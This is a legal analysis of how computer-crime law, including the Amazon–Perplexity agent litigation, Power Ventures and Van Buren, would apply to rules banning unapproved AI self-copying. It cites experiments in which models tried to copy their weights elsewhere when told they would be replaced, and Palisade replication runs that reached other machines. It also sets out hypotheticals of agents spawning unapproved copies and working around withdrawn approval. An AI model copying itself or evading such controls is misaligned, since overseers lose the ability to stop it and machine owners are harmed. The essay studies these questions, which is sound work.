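In *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), Orin Kerr argues that someone who borrows credentials is authorized only while acting as the account holder's agent. He discussed the Nosal ruling that July in a blog post, *Password-sharing case divides Ninth Circuit in Nosal II*. Wu quotes him as saying that granting somebody an account "confers rights on the account holder and her agents". A son who logs in to his mother's account to pay a bill for her is therefore authorized. If he goes back later to see how much money she has, his access is unauthorized because he is no longer acting for her, even though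 the password still works.

This makes a borrower's purpose matter even though an account holder's does not. Nathan Van Buren did not violate the CFAA when he searched a police database in exchange for a bribe, because he used his own login. A friend who had borrowed that login would have had to show that he was searching on Van Buren's behalf.

Under Kerr's test, Nosal's associates would have lacked authorization even without a revocation, because they were collecting names for a rival business rather than acting for the assistant. Power's case is less clear because users had agreed to the invitations it sent, but it sent them to promote itself. The agent in FOUND PASSWORD clearly fails the test because no account holder had asked it to do anything.

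### How the Comet assistant works

Perplexity, an AI search company, made its web browser, Comet, broadly available in October 2025. Comet includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which users switch on by clicking a tab, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to buy a lamp on Amazon. Her browser requests the page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, the browser contacts Amazon again, and the cycle repeats until the lamp is in her basket. The browser can use her stored login, so the Assistant can also reach pages that only she is supposed to see.

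Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court drew on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) for its account of this arrangement and found it consistent with both sides' descriptions.

Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Browsers normally identify themselves to websites with a short text called a user-agent string, and Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. It also tried technical blocks, and when these failed, it sued in November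 under the CFAA and section 502 of the California Penal Code.

### The March injunction

These facts closely resemble those of *Power Ventures*. In both cases, the users agreed, the server owner sent a letter of refusal, and the company in between got around a block. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco saw the case the same way. On 9 March 2026 she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She ordered the company to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

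Chesney reasoned mainly that Perplexity had permission from the users but not from Amazon. This reasoning depended on treating Perplexity as the one entering Amazon's computers, which Perplexity denied. In a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*, the company argued that it was not visiting Amazon when a Comet user did, just as Apple was not when a Safari user did. Its fallback argument was that Amazon's account holders had authorized the Assistant anyway. The obvious difficulty with this argument was that Facebook's account holders had also authorized Power.

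According to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*, Amazon argued that Perplexity itself accessed the store, because its servers steered the Assistant through it. Amazon compared Perplexity's denial to a bomber blaming the postman who delivered the bomb. When the appeal was heard in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter. He said much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

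### "A tool, not a person"

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion began with the statute, which punishes "whoever intentionally accesses" a computer. The opinion read accessing as entering, as in *Van Buren*, and "whoever" as a person, which includes companies but not software. The court wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

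That ruled out the Assistant, but the court still had to choose between Perplexity and the user. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains how the court chose. The court first asked whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and found that only the user's browser did. It then asked whether Perplexity used the Assistant as a tool to gain access, and decided that the user was the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not by themselves count as access.

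The court also worried that if Perplexity's access was a crime, prosecutors could charge its customers with helping to commit it. The California claim failed too, because although section 502 defines access more broadly, it still concerns the person who gains or causes access.

The new ruling left *Power Ventures* in place but treated it as a precedent about authorization only, because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and spent most of its opinion on authorization. Amazon lost before the court considered whose permission counted.

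The choice between user and provider is the weakest part of the court's reasoning. Perplexity is a company, so the statute's "whoever" can include it. The court acknowledged that the Assistant relied on directions from both the user and Perplexity's servers, but it singled out the user mainly because the requests reached Amazon from her computer.

Amazon pressed this point when it asked for a rehearing by 11 judges. In its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon describes a user who says only "order paper towels". Perplexity's software picks Amazon, logs in with the user's stored credentials and clicks through to the checkout. The user never chose to visit Amazon, so in Amazon's view Perplexity made all the decisions. This is a better argument than the mail bomb argument, but it is weaker when the user names the shop, and even the user in Amazon's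 example gave the browser her login and switched the Assistant on.

### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for other wrongs, and in a footnote they left intact Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. They were reviewing a temporary order, so they judged only how likely Amazon was to win.

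Different engineering might change the result. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company could still count as the party gaining access if it controlled its agent more closely or if its own servers contacted the website. Many agents already contact websites from company servers. Wu gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which OpenAI describes as using its own virtual computer. If a user asked it to buy the same lamp, the request would reach Amazon from a machine that OpenAI runs.

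MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the Ninth Circuit turned down Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place. Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The August ruling depends heavily on which machine contacted which, so it would be vulnerable if the description of the machines is wrong.

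Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions of use they had agreed to. Constantin describes both moves as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon also showed the message to users, whom the Ninth Circuit had identified as the ones accessing the site. In comments published with McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users. If Perplexity did not access Amazon, its customers did, and Amazon might have claims against them.

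### A presumption in favour of the user's agent

Wu, a lawyer writing in the online digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, thinks liability should not depend on where the software runs. In Wu's view, the same task should not become a federal crime just because a company moved its agent from the customer's laptop to a data centre.

Wu proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's authorization, wherever it runs. A website could defeat the presumption by showing that the provider had used a particular visit for its own ends. Wu takes the idea from agency law, in which an employer is liable for what an employee does on an errand for the employer, but not for what the employee does after leaving it to pursue personal business. The proposal extends Kerr's test from people who borrow passwords to companies that run software, and puts the burden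 of proof on whoever objects.

Wu gives three reasons. Agency law already treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. After *Van Buren*, a user who may enter should not lose that right by choosing the wrong tool. And a criminal law ought to give fair notice, which it can't do if guilt depends on where a program is running. Wu also cites a 2018 case in which Rimini Street, a support company, had used automated tools to download Oracle's files for Oracle's licensees, although Oracle's terms prohibited those tools. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate section 502, because Rimini had permission to take the files, even though it used a prohibited method.

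Wu thinks the presumption would still favor Perplexity. It used the screenshots to do what customers had asked. He considers Amazon's block a restriction on the customers' choice of tool, since their own logins still worked.

Wu's exception is harder to defend than his presumption, because it makes the provider's purpose decisive, and *Van Buren* took purpose out of the question of authorization. He could reply that purpose only settles whose access it is, but a provider's criminal liability would still depend on why it acted. Mixed motives are also likely to be common. For example, a company might complete a customer's purchase and, in the same visit, record prices to improve its own service.

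Proof is another difficulty, because the website's operator can't see what the user asked the software to do. Wu answers that the operator can examine the requests reaching its servers and get the remaining evidence through a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon, but a small shop would have to sue before it could find out whether it had a case.

Goldman's comments suggest a broader objection. Amazon had made its wishes clear, and server owners need a power to exclude to fend off attacks, although they also tend to overstate its reach. Wu would leave them with contract claims, technical blocks and the power to close customers' accounts. He found no sign that Amazon had closed any Assistant user's account, and notes that Amazon runs its own agent that buys from other retailers' sites. Wu's remedies are probably adequate for shopping, but they would do much less against an AI copy that had spread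 to a machine whose owner had no contract with anyone involved.

For AI copying, the largest gap is that Wu's exception applies only when the provider departs from the user's task. In some of the experiments that Air and colleagues cite, models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. No user had asked for the copying, and it served no purpose of the developer's. Wu limits an agent's authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the user's objectives, which would exclude such copying. But he also writes that only a showing about the provider's own ends displaces the presumption, so the presumption would still apply to an agent that served neither the user nor the provider.

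### OVERNIGHT TASK: whose copies are they?

The user in OVERNIGHT TASK set a deadline and got 20 copies he had never mentioned. His position is much like that of Amazon's paper-towel customer, because both asked for a result and left the method to the software.

The Ninth Circuit's textual argument would apply easily to a law that began "whoever copies an AI system without human approval". On that reading, the agent is not a "whoever", and the user made the copies because the agent ran on the user's instructions and on servers the user rented. But the court interpreted one word in one statute, and no court has to treat copying in the same way.

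If an AI agent is legally its user's tool, a rule that an AI system must not copy itself prohibits very little, because the user does the copying, as a person using a photocopier does. If the rule requires a human's approval, a defence lawyer would say that the user obviously approved of copying he did himself, so on this reading every agent with a user complies.

Treating the agent as the actor avoids that result, but a court can't imprison an agent, and an agent has no money of its own to pay a fine. A clause addressed to "AI systems" would therefore bind nobody the law can punish. The table lists the possible answers, including the one the Ninth Circuit left open.

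| Who made the 20 copies? | Was there human approval? | Whom could the law punish? |
|---|---|---|
| The user, with the agent as his tool | Yes, if making the copies counts as approving them | The user, but only if the clause requires a separate decision about copying |
| The provider, because its servers directed the agent | Unclear: the user set a deadline, and the provider may have permitted copying in general | The provider |
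| The agent | No, since nobody mentioned copies | Nobody |

The solution is to separate responsibility for an act from approval of it. A firm may have to pay when its delivery driver runs a red light, although it never approved this and may have forbidden it. A court could likewise hold the user responsible for the 20 copies and still find that he had not approved them. For this to work, the clause must define approval as a decision specifically about copying, made before the copying starts, and must place the duty on a person. For example, it could forbid anyone to operate an agent that starts copies unless a named person has decided that it may.

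The *Global Call* wording partly answers the question of who acts, since it applies to people who develop and deploy systems. But it doesn't settle whether the user here is a deployer. He rents the servers and instructs the agent, but may know nothing about how it works.

Wu's scope test would help decide whether twenty copies were too many. The copies were within the user's errand if they were necessary or incidental to finishing by morning. If five copies would have finished the job by three o'clock, the other fifteen weren't necessary, though a judge might still call them incidental. But passing the test would only show that the agent was doing the user's work, not that it had the "explicit" approval the Beijing clause requires.

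Drafters should be wary of making responsibility for a copy depend on which machine sent the command. The law firm Wilson Sonsini already advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents use. If a copying law assigned responsibility by machine, developers could send the command that starts each copy through a customer's laptop and leave the customer responsible.

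The principle leads to an even stranger result when copies make further copies. In Palisade's chain of replications, the copy that broke into the machine in India was running on a server in Finland. If the attack had been real, a rule based only on where the command came from would have attributed it to the owner of the Finnish server, who was the previous victim.

### WITHDRAWN APPROVAL: who must be told, and what must stop

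In WITHDRAWN APPROVAL, someone approves copying but withdraws his approval while 50 copies are running, and they keep making more copies. *Power Ventures* supports him because it held that permission can be revoked. Under *Nosal II*, the copies could not get around the withdrawal by asking someone more junior for permission. A clause that accepts any human's approval provides neither protection unless its drafter adds them.

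Facebook's withdrawal of permission was effective because Facebook told the company that was gaining access, in words. By the same reasoning, someone withdrawing permission for AI copying should tell whoever the law regards as doing the copying. An owner can easily get this wrong. Amazon sent its letter to Perplexity's chief executive, but the Ninth Circuit later decided that Perplexity's customers were the ones entering the store. For AI copying, the approver might be a cloud provider or a manager who never touches the agent. To withdraw approval, that person should tell the operator, who can be held responsible and may be able to stop the copies.

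Messaging all 50 copies might be the fastest way to stop them, but if they are tools, the message doesn't give anyone legal notice. A letter to the operator would give notice, but it may not stop the copies if he has lost control of them. An approval clause therefore needs both a responsible person who can be notified that approval is withdrawn and a working way to carry out the withdrawal.

Silently cancelling a password would be a poor way to withdraw approval. In *Power Ventures*, the court treated a blocked address as insufficient because the blocked person might misunderstand it. An agent with a deadline could likewise mistake a failed login for an ordinary fault and look for another route. Amazon was clearer when it told Muse users that the agent was unauthorized and why. But Amazon rejected only the agent, and the customer could still shop for herself, so she probably had not lost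 her own authorization.

If the approver is also the operator, he needs no notice that permission has been withdrawn. It is harder to decide what he must do about copies he started and no longer wants. A rule that held him liable for every copy made after he changed his mind would discourage him from ever saying that he had. It would be fairer to require him to take reasonable steps to stop the copies, and to punish him if he didn't.

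Power was liable under the CFAA for continuing to visit Facebook after receiving its letter, but the letter did not turn its earlier visits into crimes. By analogy, the first 50 copies remain approved but the fifty-first is not. A ban on copying doesn't require anyone to shut down copies that already exist. Chesney's injunction required Perplexity both to stop and to destroy the data it had collected. An approval clause could similarly require the operator to switch off running copies and delete their weights, but none of the current clauses does.

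The difference matters because each surviving copy can start copying again. If a withdrawal reached 49 of the 50 and the number of copies then doubled every day, there would be 64 copies six days later. A warning can also arrive too late, as Robert Morris's did. An approval that lapsed every few days unless renewed would remove the need for a warning, because the operator would know from the start when the copying had to stop. The copies would still need software that enforced the date.

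## Knowledge, fair warning and the people who test systems

Power Ventures broke the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook's computers after it had read Facebook's letter. Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act, and the AI clauses don't specify one. Choosing one is harder for copying than it was for hacking, because an agent may copy itself without anyone responsible for the agent knowing at the time.

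### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

The CFAA's broadest offence applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer, so a person who opens a colleague's folder by accident is innocent. It is less clear how the word applies if she opens the folder on purpose but wrongly believes that she may. The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a charging policy that shares the statute's name, requires federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that she knew the facts that made her access unauthorized, but not that she knew the law. A former employee who has read the letter ending his access knows the relevant fact, even if he thinks one last login is legal.

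The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* goes further, since sections 1 and 3 both require the accused to know that they lack permission. Section 3 requires only recklessness about harm, meaning that the accused saw a risk and unreasonably took it.

Neither section punishes recklessness about *permission*, and for AI copying this is a large gap. Suppose an operator starts an agent on her own machine. She knows from the RepliBench results that models like hers can complete many of the steps in replication. Overnight the agent copies itself to a stranger's server. She knew this might happen but did not know that it was happening, and she was entitled to start the agent. She is probably innocent under both sections, even if she took no precautions.

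The table shows how the result changes with the mental element, assuming that nobody approved the copies.

| What the law requires about the unapproved copying | She told the agent to spread | She knew it might spread and did nothing | She never considered it, but a careful operator would have | She took every sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
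| Recklessness | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Negligence | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Nothing (strict liability) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

### Copies that nobody knew about

An agent might write in its log that it has no permission to use a server. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in Amazon's case, that entry doesn't count as anyone's knowledge until a person reads it. In a company, one employee might see in the log that the agent has made new copies of itself, while another knows that nobody approved them. A prosecutor would then struggle to find one person who knew both facts.

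A knowledge requirement also favours companies that keep no logs of what their agents do, because they can truthfully say they didn't know about unapproved copies. A company that monitors its agents closely will learn about such copies and become liable if it lets them run. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but proving that someone deliberately avoided the truth is hard. A simpler rule would make monitoring a duty, so that the offence is running an agent without a reasonable way of detecting its copies. A human decides whether to run an agent that way, so a court can examine that person's state of mind.

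Strict liability would remove the problem, since a prosecutor would have to prove only that the copy existed and that nobody had approved it. This has some merit because the operator chooses the agent's permissions and holds the records, whereas the prosecutor investigates afterwards and may find that the copies have deleted the evidence.

But it would also punish people who had done nothing wrong. If scaling was on by default in LOAD and nobody had looked at the setting, the company might have committed 400 offences by serving its customers. A law that made people responsible for any unapproved copy on their machines would also cover the victims of a break-in. None of the computer crimes described so far is this strict. Even the American offence that requires no mental element for damage requires an intentional entry, as Morris's case showed.

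A common compromise in British regulatory law is the "due diligence" defence, which is available to food businesses, for example. The prosecution needn't prove knowledge, but the business escapes conviction if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. This defence would suit a company running thousands of copies, especially if the penalty were a fine. It would suit the user in OVERNIGHT TASK much less, because he rented some servers for one job and may not know what a reasonable precaution would be.

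### *United States v. Drew*

A criminal law must also give people fair warning. Under the US Constitution, a criminal statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it gives the authorities so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. The rule of lenity leaves the statute standing but requires a court to resolve a genuine ambiguity in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit relied on lenity in *Brekka* and *Nosal*, while the leading vagueness ruling on the CFAA came from a trial court.

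The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Decision on Defendant's F.R.Crim.P. 29(c) Motion* (2009) recounts prosecutors' allegation that Lori Drew, of O'Fallon, Missouri, and others created a profile on the social network MySpace for an invented 16-year-old boy, Josh Evans. They used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter. In October 2006 "Josh" told Megan that the world would be a better place without her, and she killed herself that day.

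The profile broke MySpace's terms of service, which required truthful registration details and forbade members to post someone's photograph without consent. The prosecution argued that this made Drew's use of MySpace's computers unauthorized. The felony charges also required that she had acted to further a civil wrong, the intentional infliction of emotional distress. The jury acquitted her of the felonies but convicted her of a lesser offence that required only unauthorized access.

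This left the court to decide whether deliberately breaking a website's terms could be a crime by itself. People could join MySpace by ticking a box, without opening the link to the terms at the bottom of the page. MySpace could change the terms whenever it liked by posting a notice. The terms required members to be at least 14, so Megan had broken them too. They also forbade posting phone numbers or covering the advertisements on one's own profile. MySpace eventually had more than 400 million profiles, and one of its vice presidents testified that there was no way to determine how many broke the rules.

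According to FindLaw, the judge reasoned in his provisional ruling that convicting Drew would make a criminal of anyone who had ever violated the website's terms. In his final decision, he accepted that a website's owner can limit access through written terms. But he acquitted Drew because a statute that made every conscious breach a crime would be unconstitutionally vague. Users would not know which breaches counted, and the website's owner would in effect be defining the crime.

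The word "intentionally" did not save the conviction, since almost everyone who visits a website does so intentionally. Earlier in the case, the judge had let the felony charges go ahead because they also required an intent to further a crime or civil wrong. A demanding mental element can therefore keep a broad offence from being too vague, though a weak one may not help.

The same concern soon affected California's section 502. In 2010 the trial court in Facebook's lawsuit against Power Ventures read that section as requiring a breach of some technical barrier, according to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The EFF had argued that the statute would be too vague if breaking Facebook's terms of use were enough to violate it.

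An approval clause that let private terms decide what counts as approval would have the same problem that defeated the case against Drew. The word "explicit" helps, because people generally know whether they have said yes. The Beijing clause's phrase "of similar or greater abilities" is more worrying. Suppose an agent built on a large model installs a model half that size, which is almost as good at programming but much worse at everything else. The agent's operator can't easily tell whether that counts as a copy. A criminal version of the clause would need a test that the operator could apply beforehand.

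### Aaron Swartz and what prosecutors can choose

*Drew* limited one theory in one trial court, and the CFAA remained broad. SC Magazine's *DOJ won't prosecute good faith security researchers* mentions the law's use in two very different cases, the charges against Russian intelligence operatives over the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee and the prosecution of Aaron Swartz.

Swartz was a programmer who campaigned for free access to research. In 2010 and 2011 he used MIT's network to download millions of academic articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive. MIT let guests use its network, and people on it could read JSTOR's articles, but JSTOR's terms forbade bulk downloading. When JSTOR and MIT blocked his laptop, he changed the addresses that identified it and kept downloading.

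Federal prosecutors charged him with computer crimes and wire fraud. Their first announcement gave a maximum sentence of 35 years. They later said they had offered to recommend six months if he pleaded guilty. He refused, and died by suicide in January 2013 before his trial.

No court decided whether his access was unauthorized, and the question was hard. *Drew* suggests that breaking JSTOR's terms was not enough. Getting around the blocks hurt his case more, although the Ninth Circuit later said in *Power Ventures* that evading a block on an internet address doesn't settle the matter either. When a statute is this uncertain, much depends on which charges a prosecutor chooses and what plea deal she offers. The same downloads could lead to a sentence of six months or 35 years, and a defendant has to decide whether to plead guilty without knowing whether he committed the crime.

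### The case for broad wording

Narrow wording has drawbacks too, since a statute that listed the break-in methods of 1990 would have become useless within a few years. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* notes that Parliament passed the CMA before cloud computing and ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files until the victim pays). Yet prosecutors still use the act's basic offence successfully against criminal hackers, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government pledges to rewrite Computer Misuse Act* (2025).

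Broad wording also covers insiders, who often don't have to get past any barrier. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors that the need for deterrence may be greater when a defendant used "a novel or sophisticated technique" or abused a position of trust. The department also notes in its policy that a control can show that the owner wanted to keep people out even if it fails to do so. Otherwise, every successful hacker could argue that the access was authorized.

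Broad wording in a ban on AI copying is most useful in the description of the act. A ban on "transmitting one's own weights" would miss the Palisade runs in which the agent downloaded the weights from a public website, and developers will presumably find other methods that drafters have not anticipated. A legislature can define copying broadly and still set a demanding standard for what the accused must have known. Swartz's case was troubling because the permission was unclear, not because the statute covered too many ways of downloading.

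### The 2022 charging policy

The Justice Department revised its policy in May 2022, after *Van Buren*. To charge a defendant with access "without authorization", prosecutors must now find that nobody with the power to authorize him had done so under any circumstances, and that he knew the relevant facts. They must also conclude that the case would serve the department's goals of privacy and cybersecurity.

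A charge of "exceeds authorized access" requires that computer code or configuration divide the machine into areas, such as folders or accounts, and that the defendant have entered one that was closed to him unconditionally. Prosecutors may not rely on a website's terms, or charge an employee for checking sports scores at work. They may not argue that someone's authorization ended automatically when he broke a condition. But if he later receives and understands a clear letter from the owner revoking it, they will treat him as unauthorized from then on.

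Written rules still have a small role. The policy allows a charge where a contract or policy bans someone from a particular file or folder in all circumstances. Software must create the folder, but the ban can apparently be a sentence in the staff handbook. This is close to the Congressional Research Service's reading of *Van Buren*, and it would mean the engineer in PRIVATE USE could be charged if her employer had told her never to open the commercial servers.

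Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and intended to do, "good-faith security research". This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make such systems safer. Looking for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Swartz's downloading presumably wouldn't have qualified either, since he wasn't looking for flaws.

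All of this makes the law more predictable, but a defendant can't enforce the policy. Its last paragraph says that it creates no rights against the government, and the department could rewrite it at any time. It doesn't affect civil claims either, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, so a company could still sue a researcher whom prosecutors leave alone.

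British researchers have had even less to rely on. In The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, one describes getting into a criminal's network during an investigation and admitting it to a senior police officer. The officer said not to worry, because the Crown Prosecution Service would consider the public interest. That may well be true, but a researcher would find it hard to prove to an insurer.

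### Does unclear authorization deter research?

Campaigners say researchers avoid useful work because they fear prosecution. Most of the British evidence comes from CyberUp, a coalition that wants Parliament to add a defence to the CMA. The CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) cites the campaign's own 2023 survey, in which 71% of threat intelligence researchers, who study attackers and their methods, worried about breaking the CMA by accident. It also cites a Home Office call for evidence in which two-thirds of respondents thought the CMA gave legitimate security work too little protection. The campaign's *Briefing on the Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) adds results from a later industry survey.

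| Survey | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office call for evidence, 2021 | Two-thirds found the Act's protection insufficient | People chose whether to respond, and those with complaints had more reason to |
| CyberUp, 2023 | 71% of threat intelligence researchers worried about an accidental breach | The campaign ran it and its submission gives no sample size; it measured worry, not abandoned work |
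| CyberUp, 2024 | 60% called the Act a barrier to their work, 80% saw a competitive disadvantage, and 100% supported a defence | The briefing gives no sample size, and unanimity suggests that supporters were likelier to answer |

The campaign's members also have a commercial interest. NCC Group's *Now is the time to CyberUp* describes the security company as part of the campaign, and reform would let firms like it sell services that are now legally risky.

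These surveys indicate that many people in the industry find the law unclear and dislike it, but they don't measure how much research it prevents. Better evidence would come from comparing the number of flaws researchers reported before and after a country introduced a legal defence.

The best-known individual case is also weaker evidence for a legal defence than it seems. Simon Whittaker, who runs cyber security at a consultancy in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police almost broke down his door after somebody mistakenly linked his work to WannaCry, a ransomware attack in 2017. Because the police had the facts wrong, a defence that he could raise in court might not have stopped them from coming.

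### The British attempt at a defence

CyberUp proposes two kinds of change. The first would add a condition to the definition of unauthorized access in section 17(5), which currently depends on entitlement and consent. Access would be unauthorized only if the accused also "does not reasonably believe" that the person in control would have consented if they had known about the access and the reasons for it.

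This resembles the test in *Lennon*, but the court there asked what the owner would have said, whereas the amendment's test is what the accused reasonably thought the owner would say. A researcher who guessed wrong would not be guilty if the guess was reasonable. Because the wording is part of the definition of the offence, the prosecution would presumably have to disprove the belief.

The amendment would not help someone who enters a criminal gang's server to find out whom the gang plans to attack, since no one could believe that the gang would agree. CyberUp therefore also wants a defence for acts that were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or were justified in the public interest. The accused would have to prove that this defence applies.

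Governments were slow to accept any of this. In 2023 Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended a public interest defence. In January 2025, as science minister, he rejected one, saying it might create a loophole for criminals. The policy changed on 3 December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a "statutory defence" for researchers who "spot and share vulnerabilities", if they met certain safeguards.

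The promise has proved hard to put into words. TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records that in a committee debate in February, an MP asked the technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, what ethical vulnerability research was, and he replied that he "would not wish to define it technically". In March, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Katz told the House of Lords that the government was preparing a limited defence to section 1 for "trusted" researchers. Another peer had warned of a "hacker's charter", and Katz answered that the government was working with the owners of computer systems as well as security firms.

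The King's Speech in May 2026, which set out the government's planned legislation, included CMA reform in a National Security Bill (Computer Weekly, *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*). A week later, unnamed people briefed by officials told The Record that the proposed defence was very narrow. It would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to carry out the test themselves and stop on finding a flaw, before confirming that it was real. They would also have to be British and accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council. About 300 people in an industry of nearly 70,000 have that accreditation. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

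There is still no official text to compare with these reports. Martin (2026) reported in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* on 26 November 2026 that the government expected to introduce the bill in 2027. The similarly named *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (UK Parliament, 2026) has already passed, but it deals with organisations working for foreign powers. Researchers in Britain therefore have the same legal protection as before the pledge.

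### LABORATORY TEST: an exemption for replication research

Researchers who test self-replication usually own or rent the machines, so they rarely need a defence to a hacking charge. An approval clause creates other problems for them, which depend on whether the clause concerns conduct or ability.

Under a conduct clause, the researchers can approve the copying. They can do this even in an experiment on whether a model copies itself *unprompted*, by recording in advance that they approve any copying inside a closed network and keeping the record where the model can't read it.

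An ability clause is much harder on testers, because a developer may not know whether its model can copy itself until it runs a test. If the model does copy itself, the developer has produced evidence of its own violation. A competitor that never tests has no such evidence and may be innocent under a knowledge requirement. An exemption would have to protect developers who test for the ability and report it promptly, or the law would discourage testing.

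All of the existing definitions of research would need changes. The American policy covers tests for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a model's ability to copy files and start programs may be neither. The definition that British MPs debated in February would let researchers share findings only with the people responsible for a system's security. Under that rule, the Fudan and Palisade teams could not have published their results, and legislators would know much less about what models can do.

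The reported British conditions would be even worse. A requirement to carry out tests personally makes little sense when the agent under test does the work, as it did in Palisade's experiments. The Record notes that the proposals don't address AI agents. A researcher who had to stop at the first sign of copying would also never learn whether the copy worked, which was Palisade's measure of success.

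Limiting an exemption to accredited people would keep out some impostors, but also most academics and small research groups. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, objected that such a rule would "criminalise the individual, not the act". For replication, it is better to regulate the act, because a careless expert can release a copy during a test as easily as a careless amateur can.

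Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no protection for AI-assisted security research in any of ten American state bills on advanced AI. The bills regulate developers, not researchers. But Michigan's would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious developer might respond by refusing to let its model help outside testers.

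A usable exemption would require a written plan before the test begins, naming the person in charge, the machines, the maximum number of copies and the date by which the researchers will delete the copies. It would also require actual consent from the owner of every machine. CyberUp's "reasonably believes" test is too generous here. A researcher might reasonably think a company would welcome news of a weak password, but few companies would welcome a working AI agent on their server, and the effects of a wrong guess could be difficult to undo.

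The obvious way to abuse the exemption is to call ordinary business a test. A company could run thousands of unapproved copies for paying customers and describe them as an experiment in scaling. The deletion date would help prevent this, as would a rule that exempt copies may not serve customers. A criminal could also write a research plan for a worm, but would find it harder to show that the owners of the machines it reached had consented.

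Accidents are the harder problem, because an honest researcher can satisfy every condition and still lose control of a copy. The AI Kill Switch Act's exception is too wide because it covers whatever happens during "structured testing". A replication exemption should cover only copies on the machines named in the plan. If a copy got out, the researcher would have to report it and try to stop it. Whether she had also committed a crime would depend on the mental element, and recklessness seems the right standard for someone who knew better than most people what the model might do.

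## Whether the comparison between unauthorized access and unapproved copying holds

Computer crime law is a useful guide to approval clauses only if those clauses share the features that caused trouble in computer crime law. The argument that they do has three premises.

1. Both kinds of rule forbid an act unless a particular person has permitted it.
2. Under the access laws, the scope of that permission became the main dispute.
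3. That dispute had four causes: an undefined term, several people who might give permission, private rules that might limit it, and an act that people perform every day. Approval clauses share all four.

If the premises are true, approval clauses should produce similar disputes, and courts should respond by reading the clauses narrowly, as the US Supreme Court read the CFAA in *Van Buren*. An argument from analogy can make this prediction likely, though not certain, if the four causes did produce the disputes over authorization.

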